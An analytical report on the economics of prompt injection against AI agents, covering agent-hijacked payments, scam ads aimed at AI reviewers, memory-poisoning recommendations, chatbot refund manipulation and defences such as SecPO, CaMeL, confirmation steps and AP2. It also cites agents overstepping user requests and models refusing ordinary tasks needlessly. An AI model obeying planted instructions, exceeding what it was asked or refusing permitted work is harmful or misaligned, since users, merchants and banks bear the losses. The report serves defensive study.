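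Someone who has taken over an agent's account doesn't need prompt injection to control the agent. The agent treats whoever is logged in as its user, so it will follow the thief's requests even if its developers trained it to ignore every instruction on a web page. A confirmation step helps only if the approval request goes somewhere the thief can't answer it. The spread of agents could therefore make stolen sessions more valuable while giving criminals little reason to learn injection.

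There is no published evidence yet that buyers pay extra for accounts with connected services. The offers that eSentire and ReliaQuest describe are priced by subscription level, length of access or freedom from restrictions, so most current buyers seem to want the model rather than the owner's data or money. If an account with a mailbox and a saved card regularly sold for several times the price of the same subscription without them, that would be strong evidence that buyers wanted the data or money.

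### A replacement, a supplier or an extra channel

On present evidence, prompt injection gives phishers another way to reach victims. It can put a false message in a place people trust, as in the bunq test, but the criminal still needs a fake login page and a buyer. It could also supply some access keys. It is unlikely to replace infostealers as a source of ordinary logins, because infostealers collect far more from each victim and the logins sell for little.

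Investigators could test this with evidence they already collect. Records on servers seized from phishing gangs may show how victims reached the fake pages. If a growing share came from AI assistants, and investigators also found the planted instructions, that would confirm that injection had become a working way to bring victims to those pages. Injection would be replacing phishing only if gangs kept stealing accounts while sending fewer messages and running fewer fake pages.

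Evidence that criminals are selling credentials stolen from agents might appear on the credential markets. Each log on the market that Obvane examined is labelled with the infostealer that produced it. Credentials taken from an agent wouldn't have come from an infostealer, so anyone selling a steady supply of them would need a new label or a false one. Investigators could look for keys on sale whose owners' computers showed no infection, and then check whether the owners' agents had read a planted instruction shortly before the theft.

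## Advertising fraud, manipulated rankings and refund abuse

A criminal can also profit from a language model without taking anything from its user. The money comes instead from an advertiser, a shop or an airline, often in what looks like an ordinary payment. If the main limit on injection crime is the difficulty of moving stolen money, these schemes should be among the first to become profitable.

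### How advertising fraud pays

Some advertisers pay websites each time an advertisement is shown, and some pay for each click. Others pay a commission when a visitor goes on to buy something, which is known as affiliate marketing. For example, someone who reviews running shoes might link to a shop and receive 5% of what her readers spend there. Fraudsters fake the views or clicks, or claim commission on sales they didn't bring in.

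A single advertisement view is worth roughly 0.3 cents, judging by internal Meta documents that Reuters obtained. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reports that Meta projected about $16 billion in 2024 revenue from advertisements for scams and banned goods, and estimated that it showed users 15 billion scam advertisements a day. Dividing the revenue by a year of views gives about $3 per thousand views, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same advertisements.

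The table applies that price to the earlier hypothetical attacker with $10,000 in costs. The click price is also hypothetical, and the commission is 5% of the average Muse purchase of $200.

| What the attacker receives | Income per success | Successes needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for a view | $0.003 | About 3.3 million |
| Payment for a click | $0.50 | 20,000 |
| Commission on a purchase | $10 | 1,000 |
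| Half of a $200 theft | $100 | 100 |

Fake views hardly need a language model, because software can load a page without understanding it. A model might help a bot behave more like a person. Hughes and colleagues found forum users asking for bots that could browse online marketplaces more like humans. Other users told them to use the agents that legitimate companies already sell. The AI-assisted click fraud that Hughes and colleagues saw was trivial. These fraudsters control their own agents, so they don't need prompt injection.

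Injection would matter if it redirected other people's agents, but at 0.3 cents a view a fraudster would need an enormous number of them. Commissions look more promising. Someone who got a shopping agent to credit them with a sale would earn a commission on something the user was going to buy anyway. The user would receive the right goods at the usual price, so they would have no reason to complain, and the shop would pay for a referral that never happened. This is an inference from how commissions work, and no documented case supports it yet.

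Fraudsters' websites are also losing human visitors to language models. Hughes and colleagues report that since 2024, forum users who run ad-funded sites have complained of falling income. These users blame people who ask a chatbot instead of searching, and the AI summaries Google puts above its search results.

### A scam advertisement written for an AI reviewer

Advertising companies now use language models to check advertisements before showing them. The model has to read text written by the advertiser, who may be a criminal, so it is exposed to prompt injection in the same way as the recruiter's model that reads a candidate's CV.

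In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page that advertised glasses at a false discount and showed comments from invented customers. The page also contained 24 attempts to get an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported case of its kind on a live website.

In a longer report in March 2026, Unit 42 said it knew of no confirmed success against an advertisement checker in actual use. The report's heading for the case calls it a "bypass", but the evidence does not show that the attempt succeeded. The number of attempts on one page may mean that the scammer did not know which of them would work.

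Scammers may not need prompt injection to get their advertisements approved. By its own estimate, Meta was already showing billions of scam advertisements a day. PPC Land's *Meta charged suspected fraudsters premium rates while earning billions from scam ads* reports that Meta banned advertisers only when it was at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged suspicious advertisers below that threshold higher prices. An advertiser below the threshold would save at most the surcharge by fooling the reviewer. After approval, a scammer still has to pay for the advertising and find people who believe it.

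Google's checks look stricter, judging by its own figures. Its *2025 Ads Safety Report* counts 8.3 billion advertisements blocked or removed that year, including 602 million for breaking the rules most closely associated with scams. Google stopped over 99% of the 8.3 billion before anyone saw them, but up to 83 million may have been seen first. These figures don't include the advertisements Google missed.

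Google also checks the advertisers themselves. It suspended 4 million accounts for scam-related activity in 2025, and Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them* reports that 98% of the advertisements seen in Australia came from advertisers whose identity it had verified. An identity check doesn't depend on the advertisement's wording, so text that fools the reviewing model wouldn't be enough to pass it. A scammer can still verify an identity and then cheat people.

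### Attackers' aims in Unit 42's data

The March report also sorts the planted instructions that Unit 42 found on websites by what they were trying to achieve.

| Aim | Share |
|---|---|
| Making a model produce irrelevant output | 28.6% |
| Destroying data | 14.2% |
| Getting past AI content review | 9.5% |
| Promoting a malicious website | 8.1% |
| Keeping AI systems away from a page | 8.1% |
| Making unauthorised payments | 6.2% |
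| Other | 24.8% |

(The description of Unit 42's chart gives 5.5% for content review, but the 9.5% in its text brings the total much closer to 100%.)

Attempts to pass content review or promote a malicious site made up 17.6%, nearly three times the share of attempted payments. That fits the view that criminals prefer schemes that don't require taking money from an agent's user. But the promotion category includes a website that imitated a well-known betting company, and its operator may have planned to steal from visitors.

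Unit 42 doesn't give its sample size, so the 6.2% could be five instructions out of 80 or 500 out of 8,000. The data come from its own monitoring of internet traffic, which may pick up more malicious pages than a web archive does. This could explain why Khodayari and colleagues found no payment category among more than 15,000 instructions. Unit 42 also rates severity by the action requested, not its chance of success, so a line on a website telling an AI system to delete its database counts as critical. Google suspected that many such commands were pranks.

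Some of these cases have probably been counted twice. Unit 42 describes an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal and another to donate through Stripe. A month later, Forcepoint published two cases that match those descriptions. If both companies found the same pages, combining their findings would double the apparent number of attempted thefts.

### Companies that want a recommendation

Some planted instructions are meant only to make an assistant recommend a product or website. About a tenth of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected were promotional, and the fake cryptocurrency site that Zscaler found was also designed to get recommendations.

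Microsoft (2026) found ordinary companies attempting something similar with assistants' memory. Many assistants keep notes about their users from one conversation to the next, such as a preference for formal replies. Over 60 days, the researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and identified 50 different prompts intended to add a company to those notes, typically as a source to trust. The prompts came from 31 real businesses in fields such as finance, health and legal services, including one that sold security products.

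A hijacked agent normally goes back to serving its user when the task ends, but a false note in its memory could influence answers for months. Microsoft compares the practice to adware, which keeps showing advertisements without proper consent. Microsoft doesn't report whether any of the 31 companies gained a customer. The effect varied between assistants and changed over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

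These companies may be the first regular customers for injection tools because, unlike thieves, they already have goods that people want and a merchant account to take the money. If a company spent $400 of staff time on planting a recommendation and made $40 from each new customer (both figures are invented), ten extra customers would cover the cost.

It is less certain whether they would pay for the tools. Microsoft traced the prompts to ready-made tools that were free to anyone, and some companies may have installed one without checking closely what it instructed assistants to remember. Still, Microsoft found 31 businesses using such prompts, whereas Proofpoint had seen no regular use of the tools advertised on criminal forums. The first sizeable market for prompt injection could therefore be marketing software, sold openly to people who don't think of themselves as attackers.

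Marketers use the term "generative engine optimisation" for the wider practice of writing or rewriting content so that AI systems will cite or recommend it. *SafeGEO* (2026), a study of AI systems that recommend products, cites 2024 research in which carefully written text on a product page made a model more likely to recommend the product.

China's state broadcaster, CCTV, demonstrated an extreme version of this in March 2026. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) describes how an industry insider, working with CCTV, used software sold openly on a Chinese shopping site to invent a smartwatch, giving it false specifications and AI-written reviews from customers who didn't exist. A popular chatbot soon recommended the watch, and three days later several did. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that CCTV's investigation found companies using mass-produced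 promotional articles to influence AI answers.

The smartwatch demonstration, like the false news given to trading agents, relied on false information and didn't need planted instructions, so defences against injection wouldn't protect a shopper from it.

Secretly instructing a customer's assistant to prefer one company is harder to classify than normal marketing or outright fraud. Rewriting a product page so that a model can find the battery life is normal marketing, and taking money for a watch that doesn't exist is fraud, however the buyer heard of it. With secret instructions, the product may be good, but the customer wrongly believes the advice is impartial. The harm to each person is also small and hard to notice, since someone who buys the second-best accounting software may never learn that there was a better one.

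Google's spam policies for its search engine prohibit attempts to manipulate AI answers, as well as text hidden from human visitors, and Google may rank an offending site lower or remove it. Google clarified on 15 May 2026 that its existing rules apply to AI answers, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The policy is not a law, but it could deter a legitimate business more than a scammer, because a business that has spent ten years building up its website has more to lose than someone who can start another site.

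Influence over a chatbot doesn't always bring in money either. One forum user quoted by Hughes and colleagues claimed to own more than 30% of the sources a chatbot used to answer questions on one subject, but had not yet gained any extra visitors from it.

### When the customer is the attacker

A customer who talks an airline's chatbot into an undeserved refund is using direct prompt injection to attack the airline, which pays for the refund.

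*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested five models on 100 scripts in which a customer tries to obtain something against the company's rules. The scripts cover ten kinds of service. Zhang kept only each model's first reply to each script. Two AI judges scored every reply from 0 to 5 for how far the model had gone along with the customer, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a success for the customer.

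| Type of service | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Airline support | About 56% |
| Hotel front desk | About 28% |
| Bank, car dealer and shopping hotline | Roughly 13% to 17% |
| Housing, healthcare and second-hand marketplace | Roughly 2% to 6% |

After adjusting for the type of service and the judge, Zhang found success rates of 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% for GPT-5, 14.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-4o and 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. The rate for GPT-5 was considerably higher than for the older GPT-4o, so a newer model isn't necessarily harder to persuade. Their developers have since replaced all five with newer models.

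The test used an average of ten scripts per service, a small sample for ranking industries. The airline scripts may have been more persuasive, or the airline chatbot's rules less clear. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also judged the replies, so each marked some of its own, though their judgements produced the same ranking of attack types. Zhang presents the results as a comparison within this test, not as an estimate of what happens to real companies.

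More importantly, the models had no tools and couldn't issue a refund. A reply that promises $300 costs the airline money only if its software then makes the payment or the airline has to honour the promise. The 56% is therefore a compliance rate, and the fraud's success rate could be far lower if staff have to approve large refunds. It could also be higher, because Zhang measured only the first reply, and a real customer who is refused can keep arguing or try again the next day.

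### Refunds and gift cards

Shops faced refund abuse long before they had chatbots. In an article on retail fraud, Unit 42 lists gift-card fraud and returns fraud among the most common methods of organised criminals. It bases this on one author's five and a half years in the security team of a large American retailer. Some customers also receive something they bought, then tell their bank that they never made the purchase or that it never arrived. Criminals have used AI to make fake pictures for returns fraud, perhaps showing damage that never happened.

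The same article describes how shopping agents hijacked by prompt injection might be used to steal gift cards or obtain false refunds. These scenarios are hypothetical, and the authors developed them with help from language models. According to the article, the retailer would probably bear the cost. If an agent bought something its user hadn't wanted, the user could dispute the charge, and the retailer would lose the money even though its own systems had worked correctly.

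Organised retail crime costs retailers an average of $700,000 for every $1 billion in sales, according to US Chamber of Commerce figures quoted by Unit 42. That figure covers more than refunds and gift cards. A retailer with $1 billion in sales would lose another $700,000 if its chatbot granted 14,000 undeserved refunds of $50.

A professional would find that hard to do. Suppose a fraudster wants $3,000 a week, the attack works 15% of the time (about the rate for the shopping hotline in Zhang's test), and each refund is worth $50. The fraudster would need 400 attempts a week to get 60 refunds. Most companies would expect a customer asking for a refund to have bought something, so the fraudster would also need hundreds of believable purchases and enough accounts to spread them over. The difficulty of getting those accounts would limit the fraud, much as a shortage of money mules limits bank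 theft.

Ordinary customers don't have this difficulty because each already has an account and a real purchase. If 14,000 of them each used a trick they had read about online to get $50, the shop would lose $700,000, but no customer would have made more than $50. Refund abuse could cost companies a great deal without becoming a criminal business.

### Payments that arrive late or not at all

These schemes avoid money mules, but the fraudster still depends on a company to pay. An advertising network that pays a month in arrears has a month to notice that no real people saw the advertisements. A shop can hold an affiliate's commission until the return period ends.

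The effect of a delay is easy to estimate. Let $q$ be the chance that the network detects the fraud in any one week, and $w$ the number of weeks before it pays. If it withholds everything unpaid when it detects the fraud, the share of earnings that reaches the fraudster is

$$k = (1 - q)^w$$

With a 10% chance of detection each week, a fraudster paid after four weeks keeps about 66% of the earnings, and one paid after eight weeks keeps about 43%. The longer delay reduces what fraudsters keep even if the network gets no better at detection, but honest website owners also have to wait longer.

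The amount that advertising networks withhold for fraud is harder to establish. Google took action against more than 245,000 publisher sites in 2025, but most of the pages involved contained sexual content, so the figure isn't a count of fake views or clicks.

A refund is harder to recover once it has reached a customer's card, but a company can cancel a rebooked flight before departure or an unspent gift card. It also usually knows the customer's name and payment details, and can close the account. A fraudster who resells a gift card within minutes avoids some of this risk but has to sell it for less than face value.

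Planted recommendations are the least limited by the difficulty of cashing out, because buyers who receive the right goods have little reason to dispute the charge. Google can lower the recommended shop in its search results, and the shop may lose future customers as a result, but it keeps the money from past sales.

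## Which defences make the attacks unprofitable

A criminal who plants text for agents to read loses money if too few agents read it, too few follow its instructions, each success brings in too little, banks recover too much, or the attack costs too much to run. These are the five terms in the equation for an attack's value, and different defences target each one.

| Term | Defences that change it |
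|---|---|
| Agents the attacker can reach ($N$) | Giving cards and mailboxes only to agents that need them |
| Success rate ($s$) | Model training, filters, isolating designs, confirmation steps, lists of approved payees |
| Takings per success ($g$) | Spending limits |
| Share the criminal keeps ($k$) | Delayed or reversible payments, closing receiving accounts |
| Attacker's cost ($C$) | Frequent updates, takedowns, AI models that refuse to help write attacks |

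### The break-even calculation

Setting income equal to cost gives the number of agents that have to read the payload before the attacker breaks even:

$$N = \frac{C}{s \times g \times k}$$

Suppose a criminal rents one of the tools that Proofpoint saw advertised, at $150 a month, and uses it to collect $3 payments like the fake licence fee that Zscaler found. If the criminal keeps all the money, 50 payments a month cover the rent. The table shows how many visits that would take, counting only agents able to pay, at three compliance rates from the trials by Khodayari and colleagues. The 8% rate is for the smallest models reading plain text. The other two are averages for all the models, 1.1% when they received the page's code and 0.2% when they received the web server's full response.

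| Other defences | 8% comply | 1.1% comply | 0.2% comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 625 | 4,500 | 25,000 |
| Banks recover half the money | 1,250 | 9,100 | 50,000 |
| A confirmation step stops nine attempts in ten | 6,250 | 45,500 | 250,000 |
| Both | 12,500 | 90,900 | 500,000 |

These figures come from unrelated sources. The models in those trials were summarising web pages and had no money to spend, and nobody has reported a customer using a rented tool to collect $3 fees. The calculation is useful for comparing defences, but not for estimating what anyone earns.

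Because the subscription is monthly, the attacker also needs the visits to come quickly. A page with 100 suitable visits a day would bring in $720 a month at 8%, $99 at 1.1% and $18 at 0.2%, so it would cover the fee only at 8%.

The bottom row may be too optimistic because it relies on the two defences failing independently. A payment that looks to the model like a normal part of the job will probably look normal to the user too.

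### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions. The best earlier published method, Meta-SecAlign, pairs an input that contains an injection with two answers, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the injection. Training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. To keep the model useful, the training also penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour. But the original model tended to obey injections, so the penalty limits how much the model learns to resist them.

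Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, changed the behaviour that the model has to stay close to. They use the original model's response to the same input with the injection taken out:

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{injected}}) = \pi_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability a model assigns to each possible answer. A perfectly protected model would answer as though the injection weren't there, and the developers know what that answer is because they added the injections themselves. Chen and colleagues also trained on much stronger attacks than the earlier method did.

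An automated attacker then had up to 800 tries at each of 80 agent tasks. It succeeded on 8.8% of the tasks against the new model and 78.8% against a model trained with Meta-SecAlign. The new model did about as well as the unprotected one on nine tests of ordinary work. The mean cost of finding a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90, although the higher figure rests on only seven successes. That is still less than a quarter of one month's subscription to the advertised tools, so the training is far more useful for lowering the success rate than for raising the attacker's costs.

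The method has limits. Somebody has to tell the model which text to trust, and the researchers tested it with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off. Larger models don't solve the problem either. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model tested resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had a limited budget and 66% when the attacker had the maximum budget.

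Training can also make a model too cautious. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the tasks in one test without attacks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, and they attributed much of the difference to needless refusals. A shopper whose agent keeps refusing ordinary purchases may well switch to a less careful agent.

Other defences leave the model unchanged and check what goes into it or what it is about to do. Wang and colleagues tested eight on GPT-4o-mini, and none combined good protection with usefulness and speed. Simple measures, such as putting markers around outside text, hardly slowed the agent but gave little protection. One defence, in which a second model checked each action, made the agent take about three times as long. Another blocked nearly all attempts to make the agent use the wrong tool, but the agent completed fewer than 30% of its ordinary tasks.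 Because the agent gave up early, it also ran faster than an unprotected one.

Even the stricter defences did little to stop planted text from changing the details of a permitted action, such as the account number on a payment, because they checked only whether the agent was allowed to pay.

Companies can change filters quickly, an advantage that a percentage from a single test doesn't capture. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains that Google can update its rules on confirmations, links and combinations of tools faster than it can retrain a model. If such a rule stops an attack within a week, the renter of a $150 tool has a week instead of a month to collect 50 payments.

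### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Another approach is to assume that some model will be fooled and limit what it can do. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a 2025 design that splits the agent into two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a plan, while the other reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks it against security rules before every action.

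If the user asks such an agent to pay the plumber's invoice, the first model writes a short program that finds the invoice, has the second model extract the amount and account number, and then pays. Text hidden in the invoice can't add a second payment or send an email, because the first model writes the program before the second model reads the invoice. The hidden text could still change the account number that the second model reports. To prevent that, the system needs a rule, such as paying only accounts the user has paid before.

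*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where several agents pass work to each other. With no such rules switched on, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. In the break-even calculation, the attacker would then need about 65 times as many visits. The remaining successes all happened when one agent passed outside text to another as if it were an instruction. A modified version that keeps instructions and data separate between agents stopped those too.

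In a separate test of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports comparable task performance in an earlier test, so the loss depends a good deal on the task. GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack in the test without CaMeL, so adding it made the model less useful with no measured gain in security, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might have succeeded.

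Some tasks don't suit a plan written in advance because the agent's next action depends on what it reads. Wang and colleagues found that 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed couldn't handle such tasks. For example, these designs prevent an agent from following the instructions in a file, even when the user asks it to.

If a defence stopped a shopping agent from completing 13 tasks in every 100, it would annoy every customer, while very few have so far had money stolen through injection. The company selling the agent might therefore isolate only the part that pays and leave the rest free to read and compare products. This would protect customers' money but would not stop planted recommendations.

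### Asking the user

A confirmation step gives the user a last chance to refuse. The break-even table assumes that this step stops nine attempts in ten, but people stop far fewer in experiments.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent. It took 18 actions over an imaginary day of email, travel and shopping, and seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for. The agent overstepped without being injected, but the user had much the same decision to make as in an injection attack.

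People who had to approve each of an agent's actions blocked 59.6% of the ones they hadn't requested. About a third of them let the agent add $12 travel insurance or buy a $25 airport lounge pass. They may have been less careful because no real money was at stake, but a criminal collecting $3 payments would be asking them to approve even smaller amounts.

Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and picked "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved most of what the agent asked about, including 61% of the requests to buy the insurance or the lounge pass. Overall they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. (Yan recruited extra people for this group after the random assignment had finished, so the comparison is a little weaker than it looks.)

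Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are presumably harmless. To test whether people catch dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

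The next table puts these results into the break-even calculation.

| Who decides, and on what | Share stopped | Visits needed, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| The assumption used above | 90% | 10 |
| People approving every action: $25 lounge pass | 68% | 3.1 |
| People approving every action: $12 insurance | 65% | 2.8 |
| Testers: dangerous command | 13.6% | 1.2 |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | About 5% | 1.1 |
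| Automatic check: dangerous command | 89% | 9.1 |

The two studies measured different things, and a dangerous line of code is harder to recognise than a lounge pass. Anthropic published its study to explain why it was replacing most approvals with the automatic check, so it had a reason to show how badly people do. The testers also weren't working on their own projects. Still, a company that relies on its customers to stop nine in ten thefts would need much better evidence than these studies provide.

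Other research explains some of the failures. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar approval requests, especially when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traced 80 of 290 reports to users who had let their agents act without asking, to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. Another 31 involved requests that showed a command without explaining what it would do.

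Asking users for approval less often might help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that Claude Code made 84% fewer requests when it could act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where mistakes do limited damage. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they seem to think harder about larger decisions. A shopping agent could browse and fill baskets freely and ask only before paying. Users would probably read one request a day more carefully than the fiftieth in an afternoon.

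The approval request also has to match what the agent does next. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that an agent can carry out a different action from the one the user approved.

### Limits, approved payees and narrow permissions

A spending limit works whether or not the user is watching. In the first invented example, the criminal took $200 at a time and broke even after 100 successes. A $50 limit on each payment would raise the break-even point to 400 successes. It would also have blocked the $5,000 payment in the PayPal instruction. But no limit that allows normal shopping would stop a $3 fee.

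A list of approved payees works better against small thefts. An agent that can pay only sellers its user has already accepted can't pay a $3 fee to a stranger, however convincing the website. The list suits bank transfers, since most people pay the same landlord and electricity company every month, but it suits shopping less well because people want an agent partly to find new shops.

Narrow permissions reduce the number of agents worth attacking. A coding agent seldom needs a payment card. If only one in ten of the agents that read a page can pay, the attacker needs 6,250 agent visits to break even, instead of the 625 in the break-even table.

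Users might not set these limits themselves. In Yan's study, only 16 of the 140 rules were "never" rules, although these automatically blocked 31 unrequested actions. An agent's default settings will therefore probably matter more than the ones its owner could select. Grok's wallet, for example, came with no effective limit.

### Signed payments and identified agents

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records limits like these in signed documents called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines one mandate for what the agent is buying and another for the payment. If the user is present, they see the final basket and sign for that exact purchase.

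If the user will be away at the time of purchase, the agent first draws up conditions, such as a pair of running shoes for up to $150. The user approves them on a screen controlled by ordinary software, so a language model can't alter what the user sees. The agent finds some shoes, the shop signs the contents of the basket, and the agent signs the purchase with its own digital key. Before any money moves, the shop and the company that holds the card details check the signatures and conditions, also with ordinary software.

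AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a possible attacker. AP2's checks should stop a hijacked agent from changing the amount after approval, reusing an approval for another basket or spending more than its user allowed.

The checks can't establish that the agent chose well. If planted text causes it to buy bad shoes for $149 from a dishonest shop, the purchase still passes, because the user signed the conditions, the shop signed the basket, and the price is under the limit. The designers say that the conditions limit the worst loss, but that injection may still lead to a poor purchase. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a security test of a working AP2 prototype, raises the same concern, because the signed payment still depends on a model's reasoning about what the user wants.

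Visa and Mastercard have concentrated on identifying the agent. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, an approved agent signs its requests so that shops can tell it from an unknown bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them substitute card numbers, each of which works only for a particular agent and within limits the user has set. A thief who copied such a number would struggle to use it elsewhere.

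Neither scheme can detect whether a genuine agent is following its user or a planted instruction, because a hijacked agent is still registered and still signs correctly. But identifying agents would make it easier for payment companies to notice when many of them suddenly start paying one new seller. At present, many of those payments would look like ordinary card purchases.

So these schemes mainly reduce how much money criminals take in each successful attack, and perhaps the share of it they keep. Attacks that stay within the user's limits still succeed about as often as before.

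### Recovering the money and breaking the tools

Recovering half the money hurts the attacker as much as halving the compliance rate. It may also be easier, because the bank can act after the attack and doesn't have to recognise the planted text.

The main difficulty is time, since just over half the money in the Lloyds data left the mule accounts within an hour. A bank or agent company could hold the first payment to an unfamiliar recipient for a day, which would give the user time to notice it. This would also inconvenience honest new sellers. A cryptocurrency transfer has to be held before the agent signs it, because a hold can't help once the transfer has gone through.

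Some defences still work after they are made public. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026), the Grab study of fraud rings, argues that a company can reveal how it looks for suspicious receiving accounts because, to avoid detection, a gang would have to recruit more people to receive the money. Each new recruit costs about as much as the last. A text filter needs constant updates, more than the account checks do, because an attacker who learns how the filter works may only have to change the wording.

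Closing those accounts hurt counterfeit software sellers badly but pharmacies much less, so defenders' persistence matters as much as their method. This also applies to taking down criminals' tools, since the trade in exploit kits continued after Blackhole was shut down and one infostealer network was running again within months.

Taking down an injection tool would help most where updates are slow, for example among businesses that run their own agents on older models. An update to a mass-market agent can break the tool without anyone having to find the seller.

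AI companies can also raise the toolmaker's costs by having their models refuse to help construct attacks. Chen and colleagues found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused, though some other capable models agreed. As long as toolmakers can turn to those other models, refusals will slow them down more than stop them.

### Who bears the loss

How payment law treats a payment depends mostly on whether the customer authorised it. That is hard to decide when the customer authorised an agent and a stranger misled the agent.

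In the United States, Regulation E limits a consumer's loss to $50 when someone else starts a transfer without actual authority, the consumer gets no benefit from it, and the consumer reports it promptly. A consumer who gives a relative a debit card and PIN is generally responsible if the relative overspends, until the consumer tells the bank that the relative is no longer authorized. A bank could argue that a hijacked AI agent is like the relative. The customer could reply that the thief had no authority at all, and that the rule protects people whose card or login a criminal obtained by fraud. Regulators did not write either provision with hijacked agents in mind, so the outcome is hard to predict.

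Credit cards are simpler for the customer. American law limits liability for their unauthorised use to $50 as well, and lets customers dispute charges for goods that never arrived or weren't what the seller had agreed to supply. Someone whose agent bought a fake licence key could presumably dispute the charge on those grounds without proving anything about the agent's authority, though few people would bother for $3.

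The European Union's second Payment Services Directive requires banks to refund unauthorised payments promptly. The customer bears at most €50 of the loss, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The directive also requires strong customer authentication for many online payments, which usually means two proofs of identity. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* explains that this authentication ties the customer's approval to the details of the transaction, and that AP2's signed baskets do something similar.

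That link protects customers if someone changes the amount or payee later, but it can work against them if a manipulated agent showed them the wrong payee and they approved it. The bank then has good evidence that they consented to that exact payment. If the customer approved only general conditions, their consent is more open to dispute, because a record that somebody used a payment method correctly doesn't necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment.

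According to AP2, current payment systems can't establish who is accountable for a fraudulent or mistaken payment. Its mandates would provide evidence in a dispute, but the specification leaves the rules for resolving disputes to others. A missing or altered mandate would support the customer's case, while a valid one would support the bank's, even if an injection had influenced the purchase.

Who bears the losses affects how much companies spend on protection. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's agents lose $2 million a year of their users' money to injection, and that a better defence would cost $500,000 and prevent 90% of the losses. The defence would save $1.8 million, far more than it costs. But if users and banks bear nine-tenths of the losses, the company itself saves only $180,000 and has no direct financial reason to pay for the defence. It might still do so if it feared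 bad publicity or if a bank threatened to block its agents.

Making the agent company liable would correct this, since it is the only party that can retrain the model and see what the agent read. Liability would also encourage the company to refuse more purchases or ask for more confirmations, and the evidence suggests that confirmations might protect the company in court better than they protect the customer. Banks should still bear part of the loss, because they are best placed to watch the accounts that receive the money.

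### Weaker agents and human victims

A better defence on one company's agent may leave the attacker's income almost unchanged, because planted text doesn't have to target a particular company. Any weak agent that reads it will follow it.

Suppose that 90% of the agents visiting a page comply 0.2% of the time and the other 10% comply 8% of the time. The average is 0.98%, so the tool in the break-even calculation pays for itself after about 5,100 visits. Roughly four in five successes come from the weaker 10%. Lowering their compliance rate to 0.2% would raise the break-even point to 25,000 visits, while it would rise only to 6,250 if the other agents never complied.

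The market won't necessarily make weak agents secure. They tend to run on older or cheaper models, and their makers may have the least money for security. Card networks could have more influence than the leading AI companies, because a network that registers agents could require each one to pass a security test before it can make payments. That requirement would also shut out some small developers, and if the test used fixed attacks, it would soon measure how well companies had prepared for those attacks rather than how secure their agents were.

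Attackers can also keep deceiving people, as most of them already do. The website with the $3 fee also accepted cards from human visitors, so its operator would hardly need to change anything if every agent refused to pay. Confirmation steps could lead criminals to target the people who do the confirming, just as the spread of two-factor login led to more phishing.

Good defences for agents may not reduce total fraud, because criminals can return to phishing and still find victims, but they would at least stop agents from adding to it. Defences that act on the money, such as holds on new payees and the closure of receiving accounts, apply whether the thief fooled a person or a model, so a bank can spend on them without predicting how common prompt injection will become.
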